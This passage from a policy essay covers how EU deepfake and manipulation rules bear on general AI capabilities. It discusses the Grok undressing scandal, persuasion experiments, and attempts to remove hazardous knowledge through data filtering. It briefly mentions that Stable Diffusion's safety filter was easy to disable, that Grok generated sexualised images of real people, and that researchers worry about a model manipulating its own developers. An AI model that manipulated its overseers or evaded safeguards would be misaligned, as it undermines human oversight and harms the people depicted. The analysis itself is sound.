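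Marking output also wouldn't do much to stop image tools from undressing people. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, July 2026) describes a European watchdog's test of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models. Seven would undress a woman when plainly asked. If all seven had marked their output, they would have passed California's test and still produced the images.

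### The EU ban

Until 2026, EU law dealt with sexual deepfakes indirectly, through rules on privacy and transparency. Euronews (2026) quotes Michael McNamara, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators, as saying there seemed to be "a lacuna in the law". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) filled the gap by adding two prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists forbidden AI practices. Both have applied since December 2, 2026.

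Article 5(1)(ba) covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent to that particular use. Article 5(1)(bb) covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material, except where national law gives someone a right to handle it, as the police may have. The law forbids selling, supplying, putting into service or using either kind of system.

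Read alone, these provisions would outlaw almost every good image generator, since nearly all of them could produce something forbidden. Article 5(1a) narrows the ban. A provider, meaning the company that offers the system, breaks the law if making such material is the system's intended purpose. A provider whose system has some other purpose breaks the law only if two things are both true:

- The system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or features make the forbidden material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification.
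- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent that outcome, allowing for foreseeable misuse, and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

The intended-purpose rule deals with dedicated undressing apps. Miotti and Wasil had pointed out that under an earlier British bill, which depended on intent, the seller of such an app could claim to serve only people who consented. The EU addresses this by requiring providers of tools meant to make intimate images of real people to distribute them in a way that allows reliable collection and proof of the depicted person's consent.

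The fines may deter the makers of these apps less than they appear to. The maximum is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but Jarovsky notes that small and medium-sized companies face whichever is *lower*. An app company with a turnover of €1 million therefore risks at most €70,000. A large company with a turnover of €100 billion risks up to €7 billion, which gives the developers of general systems a much stronger reason to comply.

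Losing access to customers may hurt a small app company more. On the day the ban took effect, the European Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop nudification apps from spreading, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. It made these requests under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms.

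For users, the ban applies only to someone who uses a system *for the purpose* of making the forbidden material. This probably doesn't include private individuals, although Alexandersson (2026) reads it that way in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, a Swedish commentary. The AI Act calls a user with legal duties a "deployer", and its definition excludes personal, non-professional activity. The 2026 amendment didn't change that definition. A teenager who uses AI to make a nude image from a classmate's photo is more likely to face national criminal law.

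### What a general image model must do to comply

If a company sells a general assistant that can edit photographs but doesn't intend it to make sexual images, the question is whether such images are foreseeable and reproducible. The company can find out by trying a range of requests many times, with photographs it has permission to use. If the model has learned what naked bodies look like and accepts uploaded photos, such images will usually be both foreseeable and reproducible.

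The company can then either reduce the ability or keep it and add safeguards. Both are acceptable under the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before a regulation's binding articles. According to recital 12, the ban "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" of systems that generate images, video or audio. The recital lists measures such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, restricting use, detecting abuse and acting on reports. Most of these are safeguards. Data cleaning affects what the model learns in the first place, but the company may choose other measures.

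The cheapest way for a company that hosts its own model to comply is probably to filter uploaded photos and requests, check each image before the user sees it, and provide a way to report failures. Software can't reliably determine whether a face belongs to a real person, and it can't detect whether that person consented, so the company will find it easier to block all realistic nudity in edited photographs than to sort lawful requests from unlawful ones. This may block some legitimate uses, but it doesn't change the model's underlying ability to generate images.

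Under the recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, so a filter that was good enough in 2026 may not be in 2028. If users find a way around it that requires no significant technical modification, the company must take reasonable corrective action. Together, these rules could make companies keep improving their safeguards, which is more than most companion laws require.

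The ban has limits that a company could use. It covers intimate parts and explicit sexual activity, and recital 12 excludes realistic partial nudity that shows neither. The ban also excludes cartoonish images and physically impossible bodies. An assistant that generates an image of a stranger in an ordinary bikini would therefore usually be legal under this provision, although it might break other laws.

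The hardest question is whether the ban covers open-weight models. The AI Act exempts much open-source software from its rules, but not from the prohibitions in Article 5. Alexandersson explains that someone who modifies a general model and offers a finished system for making the forbidden images can fall under the ban, but it is unclear whether someone who distributes only the parameters does. This is unclear because the ban applies to systems, and the Act treats a model as a component that becomes a system when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface.

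If a court decided that publishing an image model did count, it would then have to decide what "significant technical modification" means. Users of the first open-weight version of Stable Diffusion, an image model, could disable its safety filter by changing very little code. If the court considered a change that small insignificant, supplying a filter with the model wouldn't protect the developer, who would have to build the safeguard into the parameters, clean the training data or keep the model private.

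The European Union reduced this possibility in the recitals, which say that corrective measures should be reasonable given how the provider released the system, and give open-source releases as an example. AlgorithmWatch, a German group that studies automated decision-making, had asked for something similar in *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), which supported liability only for systems without adequate safeguards and warned that overregulation could endanger open-source development. The final text closely follows the group's position on liability but leaves the protection of open-source development partly to interpretation.

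On December 2, the Commission published draft guidelines on the ban, and it is taking comments until January 8, 2027. The final version's definition of significant modification will matter more to open-weight developers than anything else in it.

### Grok as a test

The ban was partly a response to Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI had built into the social network X. In late December 2025, users discovered they could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to put her in a bikini or less. Grok then posted the altered pictures publicly, including some of children.

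Regulators reacted within days. India's technology ministry ordered X to deal with the images and report back, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom opened an investigation on January 12, and California's attorney general demanded that xAI stop producing and distributing the material. Later that month, the European Commission began investigating under the DSA whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to the platform. These demands concerned the images and how risk was handled, and xAI could decide how to meet them.

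On January 9, the company limited image generation through Grok's account on X to paying subscribers. This product change kept the ability available to anyone willing to pay and be identified by a payment card. On January 14, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit photos of real people into revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also announced that it would block the generation of such images in countries where they were illegal.

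The edit block was a safeguard, and the blocks by country show that the underlying ability remained, since a request that failed in one country could succeed in another. The safeguard was also incomplete at first. BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026), citing Politico, reported that the announced measures did not apply to users of Grok's built-in assistant.

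None of the changes xAI announced would have affected Grok's reasoning or coding. The scandal also didn't stop the company from improving its image and video generator. In early February, xAI released Grok Imagine 1.0, which could make longer clips than before. We can't know whether the scandal delayed this release, but the timeline makes a delay of more than a few weeks unlikely.

The episode also exposed a gap in the DSA, which applies to online platforms and search engines. The Commission could act against Grok because xAI had integrated it into X, but an independent undressing app may fall outside the DSA, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain*. The AI Act ban covers both, but it would miss some of the altered pictures that caused the outrage in January, because many showed women in bikinis. xAI's earlier voluntary restriction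 went further than the ban on such pictures.

### The ControlAI proposal

Two years earlier, Miotti and Wasil had proposed a much stronger plan in *Combatting deepfakes*, written at ControlAI, a group that campaigns on the risk of human extinction from AI. They argue that everyone along the supply chain should have to take reasonable steps to prevent deepfakes, because punishing users is not enough. Their definition of a deepfake covers sexual images as well as fake voices and videos used for fraud or political deception.

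Developers would be liable for *negligence*, the legal term for failing to take reasonable care. To avoid liability, a developer would have to show that it had used techniques to prevent its model from making deepfakes and that users couldn't easily get around those techniques. It would also have to guarantee that its training data contained no illegal material. As a precedent, Miotti and Wasil cite satellite-navigation chips, which manufacturers must design to stop working above certain speeds so that nobody can use them in weapons.

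Model providers and cloud companies would be liable if they failed to watch for misuse and cut off the people responsible. Reasonable steps would include verifying accounts and offering models only through an interface where the provider can withdraw access. This approach is based on the "know your customer" rules that require banks to establish who their clients are and report suspicious activity. Miotti and Wasil also describe how a supplier of computing power voluntarily dropped Civitai, a model-sharing site, after researchers found child abuse imagery connected to it. They want the law to require such action.

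The table compares the proposal with the deepfake laws described above.

| Proposed duty | Effect on general models | What legislators adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Make it a crime to create or share deepfakes | None | Offences in the UK and US, with different scope |
| Developers must prevent deepfakes or face liability | Covers any model that makes realistic images, video or voices | The EU requires safeguards, for sexual material only |
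| Developers must guarantee lawful training data | Covers the same models before training | The EU lists data cleaning as one option |
| Providers must be able to withdraw access | Would end open-weight releases of these models | Not adopted |
| Providers must verify and monitor users | Covers hosted general assistants | The EU lists abuse detection as one option |
| Cloud companies must check customers | Could cover customers running any kind of model | Not adopted |

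The rule on withdrawable access would have affected model publishing the most, because no open-weight image or voice model could satisfy it. Miotti and Wasil accept this consequence. Discussing a faked call from President Biden to voters in New Hampshire, they say that under their plan malicious users could reach deepfake technology only through controlled interfaces. That seems too optimistic, because people already had copies of capable image models in 2024 and could run them on home computers.

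Customer checks at cloud companies come closest to restraining the dangerous capabilities discussed earlier. A cloud company often can't tell in advance whether a customer will use its chips to make images or to attack computer networks, so to comply with a deepfake law it would have to identify customers and look for suspicious activity across its business. The same records could help an investigator trace someone running a hacking model. The checks would not stop an identified, law-abiding company from training a more capable model, and they would not cover chips that a developer owns.

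Legislators left out these two duties and adopted the parts that companies can comply with more cheaply. They also adopted marking, which Miotti and Wasil had said should not replace real regulation. One explanation is that the two duties affect many people who have nothing to do with sexual deepfakes, including researchers who use open-weight models and businesses that rent computing power. A legislator who wants to help victims can avoid a fight with those groups by requiring filters instead. Free-speech law is also an obstacle in the United States, although Miotti and Wasil argue that exceptions for parody, commentary and similar uses could solve this, as they do in copyright and defamation law.

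### Whether image generation matters to catastrophic risk

Image generation contributes little to the dangers that safety frameworks track most closely. The models that broke into AISI's simulated company network didn't need to generate images. A language model can find a software flaw or plan an experiment with a virus without being able to produce a picture, while a specialised image model such as Stable Diffusion can do neither. The ability to interpret images is more useful to an AI agent, which may have to read a screenshot or a diagram, but deepfake laws don't restrict that ability because they apply to what a model produces.

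The case is better for fake voices and video. Miotti and Wasil mention a deepfake in which President Zelensky appeared to tell Ukrainian soldiers to surrender, as well as warnings from the US Defense Department about fraud and phishing. A cloned voice could persuade an employee to reset a password, which would help an attacker enter a network that resists purely technical methods. In a military crisis, a convincing fake order might do great damage before anyone could check it. These dangers are real, but the laws in force mostly concern sexual images, and a filter that blocks nudity will not stop a fake video of a general giving orders.

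The EU's wording gives little support for extending these limits from image models to language models. Article 5(1)(ba) covers images, video, audio and similar material, and the EU directive behind Article 5(1)(bb) defines abuse material mainly by what it visually depicts. A developer of an open-weight model with both text and image abilities could leave out the part that generates images and publish the rest. This would make the model less useful to artists and designers, but not to someone who wanted it for hacking.

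The test in Article 5(1a) would be easier to reuse than the ban itself. A legislature could keep the test's structure but replace intimate images with another harm, such as working attacks on hospitals or power stations. The law would then prohibit supplying a system whose capabilities made such attacks foreseeable and reproducible, unless adequate safeguards prevented them. For hosted models, this would resemble what leading developers already try to do. For open-weight models, it could amount to a ban on release if the safeguards were easy to remove and the law covered weights released on their own.

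Legislators would have to pass that law separately, against opponents who had little reason to resist the ban on undressing apps. Open-weight language models have far more commercial and scientific users than undressing tools do, and many of their legitimate uses depend on the same coding ability that makes the models dangerous. A developer can block nudity in edited photographs and lose few paying customers, but it can't block everything that might help an attacker without also refusing people trying to secure their own networks.

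## Rules on persuasion and manipulation

Rules on manipulation are more likely than rules on sexual images to also restrain dangerous general capabilities. Legislators want to stop chatbots from tricking people into decisions that hurt them, and safety researchers fear a stronger form of the same ability, which might sway whole electorates or the employees who are supposed to check whether a model is safe. A rule that weakened this ability in today's models would restrain a danger that Google DeepMind already lists as severe, even if legislators wrote the rule only to prevent scams.

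Whether a rule can limit how persuasive models are depends partly on its wording and partly on where persuasiveness comes from. Developers might add it in post-training, or users might bring it out with the right instructions, and in either case a law could target it separately. But if models become more persuasive just by getting larger, a law could limit persuasiveness only by limiting general models.

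### The EU ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned manipulative AI since February 2025. The ban applies to selling, supplying or using an AI system only if the system uses a forbidden technique, materially distorts someone's behaviour, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. It is on the same list of prohibited practices as the newer ban on undressing apps and carries the same maximum fines. Suppose a campaign group runs a chatbot that argues to voters that inheritance tax should be abolished, and openly labels it as an AI working for the campaign.

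The forbidden techniques are subliminal ones, which work below a person's awareness, and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones. An honest, clearly labelled chatbot uses neither. The Commission's guidelines on the ban treat lawful persuasion as permitted. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) explains that the guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The chatbot would be using a deceptive technique if the campaign had it pose as an undecided neighbour or cite invented statistics. It is less clear whether the ban covers accidental factual errors, which persuasive chatbots often make.

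A distortion of behaviour is material if it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and so leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The distortion can be either the objective or the effect, so a regulator need not prove that the campaign intended it. A vote or a donation counts as a decision, but a change of opinion alone does not. Even then, the regulator would still have to show that the chatbot impaired the person's judgement, and the campaign could answer that its chatbot gave people more facts.

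The last element, significant harm, is the hardest to apply to politics. The guidelines cover physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. Someone who gives their savings to a fake charity suffers such harm, but someone who votes to abolish a tax doesn't obviously suffer any, even if a million others vote the same way. People fear that highly persuasive AI could cause a small distortion across a whole electorate, which a regulator would struggle to describe as significant harm to anyone in particular.

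So the campaign's chatbot is probably legal under Article 5. Another part of the AI Act classifies systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight, but those duties don't apply yet.

The ban does cover general assistants. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the guidelines say providers should not release a general-purpose system that is "reasonably likely" to behave, or be used, in a prohibited way. If a dishonest campaign used ChatGPT, OpenAI therefore couldn't simply blame the campaign. But the guidelines discuss systems rather than the models inside them, and they divide responsibility according to who is best placed to prevent the harm. A provider that prohibits deceptive campaigning, trains its assistant to refuse such requests and looks for violations has probably met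 its share of that responsibility, and none of these measures requires a less capable model.

The Act also excludes research and development before a system reaches the market, so a company can build and study a very manipulative model without breaking the ban. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the guidelines also count in-house development as putting a system into service, which makes it unclear whether the ban covers models that a company uses only internally.

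A year after the prohibitions took effect, no authority had announced any action under them. National authorities are responsible for most of the enforcement, and some countries plan to divide it further. A bill published in Ireland in February 2026 would split enforcement among the central bank, the media regulator, the data protection authority and a workplace relations body.

### What the Code of Practice adds

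The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models covers the political harm that Article 5 mostly misses. It defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, so nobody has to show that a particular voter was harmed. Companies that sign the code agree to assess this risk for their most capable models and keep it at an acceptable level.

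Article 5 applies to a finished system and its use, while the code applies to the model, including before release. The code could in principle require a company to delay or retrain a model because it was too persuasive, but in practice the company decides how to assess the risk and what to do about it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) shows how much room this leaves. The document, published in May, explains how the company complies with the EU code and California's frontier law. It sets out three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, for biological and similar weapons, and for loss of control. It also lists harmful manipulation, including election interference, but has no tiers for it and describes the company's approach as exploratory. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may deal with this risk better than testing the model beforehand.

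This argument has some merit. An influence operation needs many conversations, and a company can look across accounts for suspicious patterns that it would never see in a test of one conversation. But the code's duty applies to the model, and OpenAI proposes to meet it mainly with a safeguard.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind disagree

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracked persuasion as a separate possible catastrophic risk, alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. It dropped persuasion from version 2, *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company would handle persuasion through its Model Spec (which describes how its models should behave), limits on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

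Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were divided over the new version as a whole. Some praised its clearer risk categories. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, the writer accepted some of the changes but was "definitely not okay with" the removal of persuasion. OpenAI still calls the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework, but did not mention restoring persuasion.

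Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework that September, and the category is still in version 3.1, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, enough to make severe harm reasonably likely. Google calls this threshold exploratory. It recommends only moderate security against theft of such a model, arguing that the harm would develop fairly slowly and society could defend itself.

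The companies differ less in practice than their lists suggest. If a Google model crossed the threshold, Google would have to reduce the risk to an acceptable level before releasing the model to outsiders. The framework explicitly exempts internal use and further development from this condition. It also lets Google consider rival models, so if a competitor already offers similar abilities with weaker safeguards, Google may judge that its release adds little risk.

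Google commits to testing for manipulation before release. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with over 10,000 participants in the UK, the US and India. The researchers sometimes told the model to manipulate people and sometimes didn't, then looked at the effect on people's simulated investments or preferences for dietary supplements. The model used manipulative tactics most when explicitly told to, and it was least effective at influencing people on health.

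Success in one area did not predict success in another. King sees this as a reason to test each area separately, and cautions that these laboratory results may not predict behaviour elsewhere. The finding also gives some support to OpenAI's doubts, because a single pre-release score for manipulation could be quite misleading.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at AISI and several universities, reports the largest experiment on where persuasiveness comes from. In it, 76,977 British adults rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement on one of 707 political issues, talked for about nine minutes with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The effect is the difference in final agreement between these people and a control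 group that had no persuasive conversation.

To isolate the effect of scale, the researchers gave open-weight models of very different sizes the same post-training. Among these models, each tenfold increase in training compute added 1.83 percentage points of persuasion. Across all the models, including commercial ones, the same increase added 1.59 points. Among models post-trained by their developers, the researchers found no reliable relationship between scale and persuasion.

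Two versions of GPT-4o had the same estimated scale, but the March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the one from August 2024. At a gain of 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, a developer would need about 160 times as much computing power to get the same improvement from scale.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models directly for persuasion. They used 56,283 earlier conversations to build a reward model, which predicts how much a reply will change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from roughly 6 points to 9, about level with the older GPT-4o. The gain for commercial models was much smaller. Training the open-weight models to imitate the most successful conversations had no significant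 effect.

The table compares the gains and shows which layer a law would have to reach to prevent each one.

| Change | Gain in percentage points | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 | Pretraining |
| A newer version of GPT-4o | 3.50 | General post-training |
| Reward model added to open-weight models | 2.32 | Persuasion training and product |
| Reward model added to commercial models | 0.63 | Persuasion training and product |
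| Telling the model to argue with facts, compared with a basic instruction to persuade | 2.29 | Use |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.43 | Product |

Most of these changes worked by getting models to make more factual claims. Instructions to provide information persuaded people more than instructions to tell stories or appeal to moral values. But making more claims also made models less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to argue with facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors themselves didn't seem to add to persuasion, since telling one model to invent information made it no more persuasive.

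These results support the view that a law could target persuasion separately, but less strongly than the table suggests. The small gain from scale is per tenfold increase, and the models in the study differed by a factor of more than 10,000, so scale accounts for 6 or 7 points across the whole range. The biggest single gain came from an ordinary update by OpenAI, which was presumably trying to build a better general assistant, so a law against training models to persuade would not have stopped that update. The important distinction for a legislator is between training *for persuasion* and everything else developers do to improve a model, whether in pretraining or afterwards.

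Other comparisons between models have had mixed results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference between the GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3 families, but it had only three to five results for each, too few to rule out a real difference. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that models from late 2025 were more persuasive than real campaign advertisements, while older models had only matched them. Newer models usually differ from older ones in both scale and post-training, so this comparison can't show which made them more persuasive.

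Evidence that specialised training improves persuasion has since grown. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026), researchers trained a model to persuade another AI model, then tested it on two models not used in training. It won acceptance 75% of the time from GPT-5.6 Luna and 45% of the time from Claude Haiku 4.5, more often than any model the researchers had only instructed to persuade. However, people may respond quite differently from AI models.

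### Expert persuaders and real decisions

Two sets of experiments from 2026 went beyond measuring ten-point shifts of opinion in a survey, which may not sound catastrophic. They tested whether AI beats professional persuaders and whether it changes what people do.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI systems and several groups of people in 18,978 text conversations. The strongest group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI was still more persuasive than they were by 4.6 points, and more persuasive than professional fundraisers from a British canvassing firm by 5.9 points.

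The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a tool that showed them how the AI would have argued in their place. The AI's lead shrank to 4.1 points. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took around 95 seconds, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human-length messages at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

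The AI systems in these experiments, which included models as recent as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, moved opinion by roughly 13 to 14 points, compared with almost 12 for the best model in the 2025 study. The studies used different issues and instructions, so the comparison is rough, but persuasion seems to have improved far less than coding over the same period. If so, general progress doesn't necessarily bring equal progress in persuasion, at least in short conversations. There may also be a limit to how far anyone will change their mind in 15 minutes.

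The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

The same experiments tested real decisions by letting participants give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had a neutral conversation, those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more and those who talked to the fundraisers gave about 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

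In a separate project, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) recruited 14,779 British adults and had AI models urge them to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare (*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*). A signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address on a separate website. Conversations with the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

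The conditions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and across 15 combinations of model and conversation type the two effects were almost uncorrelated (0.05). Instructions to argue with facts were among the best for changing opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures. They still added 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies. Opinions changed mostly among people who had disagreed with the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it.

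This matters for Article 5 because the ban is about decisions. A regulator couldn't use an opinion survey as proof that a chatbot distorts behaviour. The petition experiments come closer to proof, but persuading a supporter of animal welfare to sign a petition about it hardly impairs their judgement. Both projects also paid people to take part in the conversations, whereas a campaign has to get voters to talk to its chatbot, which may be harder than persuading them. And people risk little by signing a petition or giving away part of a £1 bonus, so neither experiment provides much evidence about riskier decisions.

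### What a rule on persuasion could restrain

A legislator could ban some of the methods in these experiments with almost no effect on general capability. The clearest candidate is training a model with a reward for changing people's minds. The 2025 researchers needed tens of thousands of conversations, with beliefs measured before and after, to build such a reward. A company would have to collect this data deliberately, and an auditor could look for it. A developer that gave up this training would lose little, since it added less than a point to the commercial models' persuasiveness.

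A law could also limit how chatbots argue about politics. The debater experiments suggest that shorter and slower replies would remove much of the AI's advantage in changing opinions. These limits would not change the underlying model. Users wouldn't accept a 90-second delay and a 50-word limit when asking for help with code, so the provider would have to recognise political persuasion and apply the limits only there. We also don't know whether such limits would reduce effects on behaviour, where factual argument matters less. Labelling messages as AI-generated would probably do even less, since in research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, telling people that a message came from AI did not make it less persuasive.

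A rule about results would be more ambitious. Suppose a regulator capped persuasiveness at 12 points on the scale of the 2025 study. The newer GPT-4o, at 11.8, would pass. A similar model with ten times the computing power would fail, scoring about 13.4 if the average trend held. In theory, the cap would therefore limit how large a model can be.

But a developer would probably try post-training before it cancelled a larger model. The older GPT-4o scored only 8.6 with about the same computing power, so it seems possible to make a model much less persuasive without shrinking it. None of these experiments tried this, however. Models persuade largely by producing relevant facts quickly, so the developer might have to make the model less informative in arguments, and we don't know how much that would harm its other uses.

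If post-training failed to bring a model's persuasiveness under the cap, the regulator would have to either allow the model or block it for being a point or two too persuasive, even though it was useful for medicine and programming. Most regulators would allow it. The cap would therefore be much more likely to do nothing than to restrain all general abilities.

Open-weight models weaken every version of the rule. If a model that runs on a laptop can persuade people about as well as the older GPT-4o, a political campaign or a foreign government doesn't need a frontier developer's help. A law can still punish the campaign if someone identifies it. Against a foreign government, controls on the accounts and messaging services it needs to reach voters are probably more useful than any limit on models.

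An effective persuasion rule would therefore restrain manipulation by the public versions of the best models, and perhaps some cyberattacks that begin by deceiving an employee. It would not restrain a model's other hacking abilities, its knowledge of biology, or its usefulness for AI research.

A ban on training models to change people's minds might do more about a model that manipulates its own developers. Safeguards for customers don't protect the engineers and auditors who work with the model inside the company, and Google's framework doesn't require its manipulation safeguards there. The ban would help somewhat, because the internal model would also lack that training. Legislators would have to define such training carefully, because developers already reward models for answers that users approve of, which is partly how GPT-4o became sycophantic.

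## Whether one harmful ability can be removed without weakening the rest

The persuasion experiments don't show what else a model would lose if its developer made it less persuasive. The same uncertainty applies to any law that requires a developer to remove an ability from a model, and it creates a dilemma for people who hope such laws will restrain AI.

A law against a specific harm restrains general capability only if it burdens the whole model, and few legislators would vote for such a law. If a developer can cleanly remove the harmful ability, a law requiring its removal will work, but the developer will still sell a model that reasons, codes and hacks as well as before. If the harmful ability depends on the same skills as many useful ones, the law must either burden the whole model or accept safeguards that leave the ability in place. The EU did the latter when it required adequate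 safeguards against sexual deepfakes.

The dilemma doesn't apply when a law targets an ability that is dangerous in itself, such as hacking, because a safety researcher would want that ability removed without weakening the rest. The chatbot and deepfake laws in force don't require this, but one developer has tried it voluntarily, and its results show how cleanly an ability can be removed.

### Measuring whether abilities rise together

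One way to look for entanglement is to compare existing models. If every model that is good at mathematics is also good at hacking, the two abilities may be hard to separate. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for this, though its purpose was to catch companies presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

The method starts with the scores of many models on ordinary *benchmarks*, which are standard tests of abilities such as reasoning or general knowledge. The researcher rescales each benchmark to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that a test with widely spread scores doesn't dominate. The researcher then finds the *first principal component*, the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. A model's value on this combination is its general capability score. Finally, the researcher ranks the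 models by capability score and by their scores on a harm-related benchmark, and calculates the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Here is an example with five invented models.

| Model | Knowledge test | Maths test | Capability score | Hacking test | Harmful replies to teenagers |
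|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 10% | −2.12 | 12% | 6% |
| B | 60% | 30% | −0.35 | 20% | 8% |
| C | 55% | 50% | 0.00 | 35% | 3% |
| D | 65% | 40% | 0.35 | 30% | 9% |
| E | 75% | 70% | 2.12 | 60% | 5% |

The knowledge test has an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, and the maths test has an average of 40 and a standard deviation of 20. Model E is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both. With only two benchmarks that rise together, the first component always weights them equally, at about 0.707 each, so E's capability score is 0.707 × (1.5 + 1.5) = 2.12. The tests have a correlation of 0.85, so the component captures (1 + 0.85) / 2, or 92.5%, of the variation between models.

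For five models without ties, the Spearman correlation is 1 minus one-twentieth of the sum of the squared differences in rank. On the hacking test, only C and D swap places, so the sum is 2 and the correlation is 0.9. For harmful replies, the sum is 22 and the correlation is −0.1. In this invented market, stronger models are better hackers, but strength is almost uncorrelated with harmful replies to teenagers. A law on harmful replies could hold every developer to C's standard without requiring any of them to make a weaker model.

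Real models show a similar pattern. Ren and colleagues applied the method to 26 chat models and 12 capability benchmarks, and the first component captured about 71% of the variation. Scores on tests of knowledge that could help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks correlated with capability at 0.81 to 0.88. Ren and colleagues print these correlations as negative numbers because they count a low score as safer. For comparison, scores on the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at about 0.82.

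Tests of how models behave gave different results. Scores on three tests of social bias correlated only weakly with capability (between −0.37 and 0.33). More capable models were somewhat worse at resisting jailbreaks and clearly worse at avoiding flattery (a correlation of −0.67). *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models resort to dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safe behaviour and users' ratings of general quality.

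Chatbot laws mostly target *tendencies*, meaning things a model is inclined to do, such as encouraging self-harm. Safety frameworks mostly list knowledge and skills. These results suggest that the two halves of the dilemma apply to different laws. A developer can change a tendency and keep the capability, so a chatbot law probably won't reduce dangerous abilities. A law against hazardous knowledge or skills is more likely to affect a model's other abilities.

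Later work gives reasons for caution about the single score. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that one component captured 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. Yet a test of writing short programs had almost no correlation (0.04) with a hard test of general knowledge, so one component can account for most of the variation even when some abilities are nearly independent. Principal component analysis also always produces a first component, whether or not the models have anything like general ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that the analysis is therefore not a model of ability that data could refute.

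The larger limitation is that these correlations describe models whose developers mostly weren't trying to separate the abilities. They don't show whether removing one ability would weaken the others. To find out, someone has to remove it and test what remains.

### Filtering the training data

The most thorough method is to keep the unwanted material out of the model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on text screened in different ways.

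The researchers first made a blocklist of terms from 24,453 documents on risky biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms went straight into the training data, so almost 92% of documents needed no further screening. In one version of the filter, a small classifier then checked the flagged documents from the last stage of training, and the researchers restored those it classified as harmless. In the strictest version, they removed everything the blocklist had flagged. Screening with the classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

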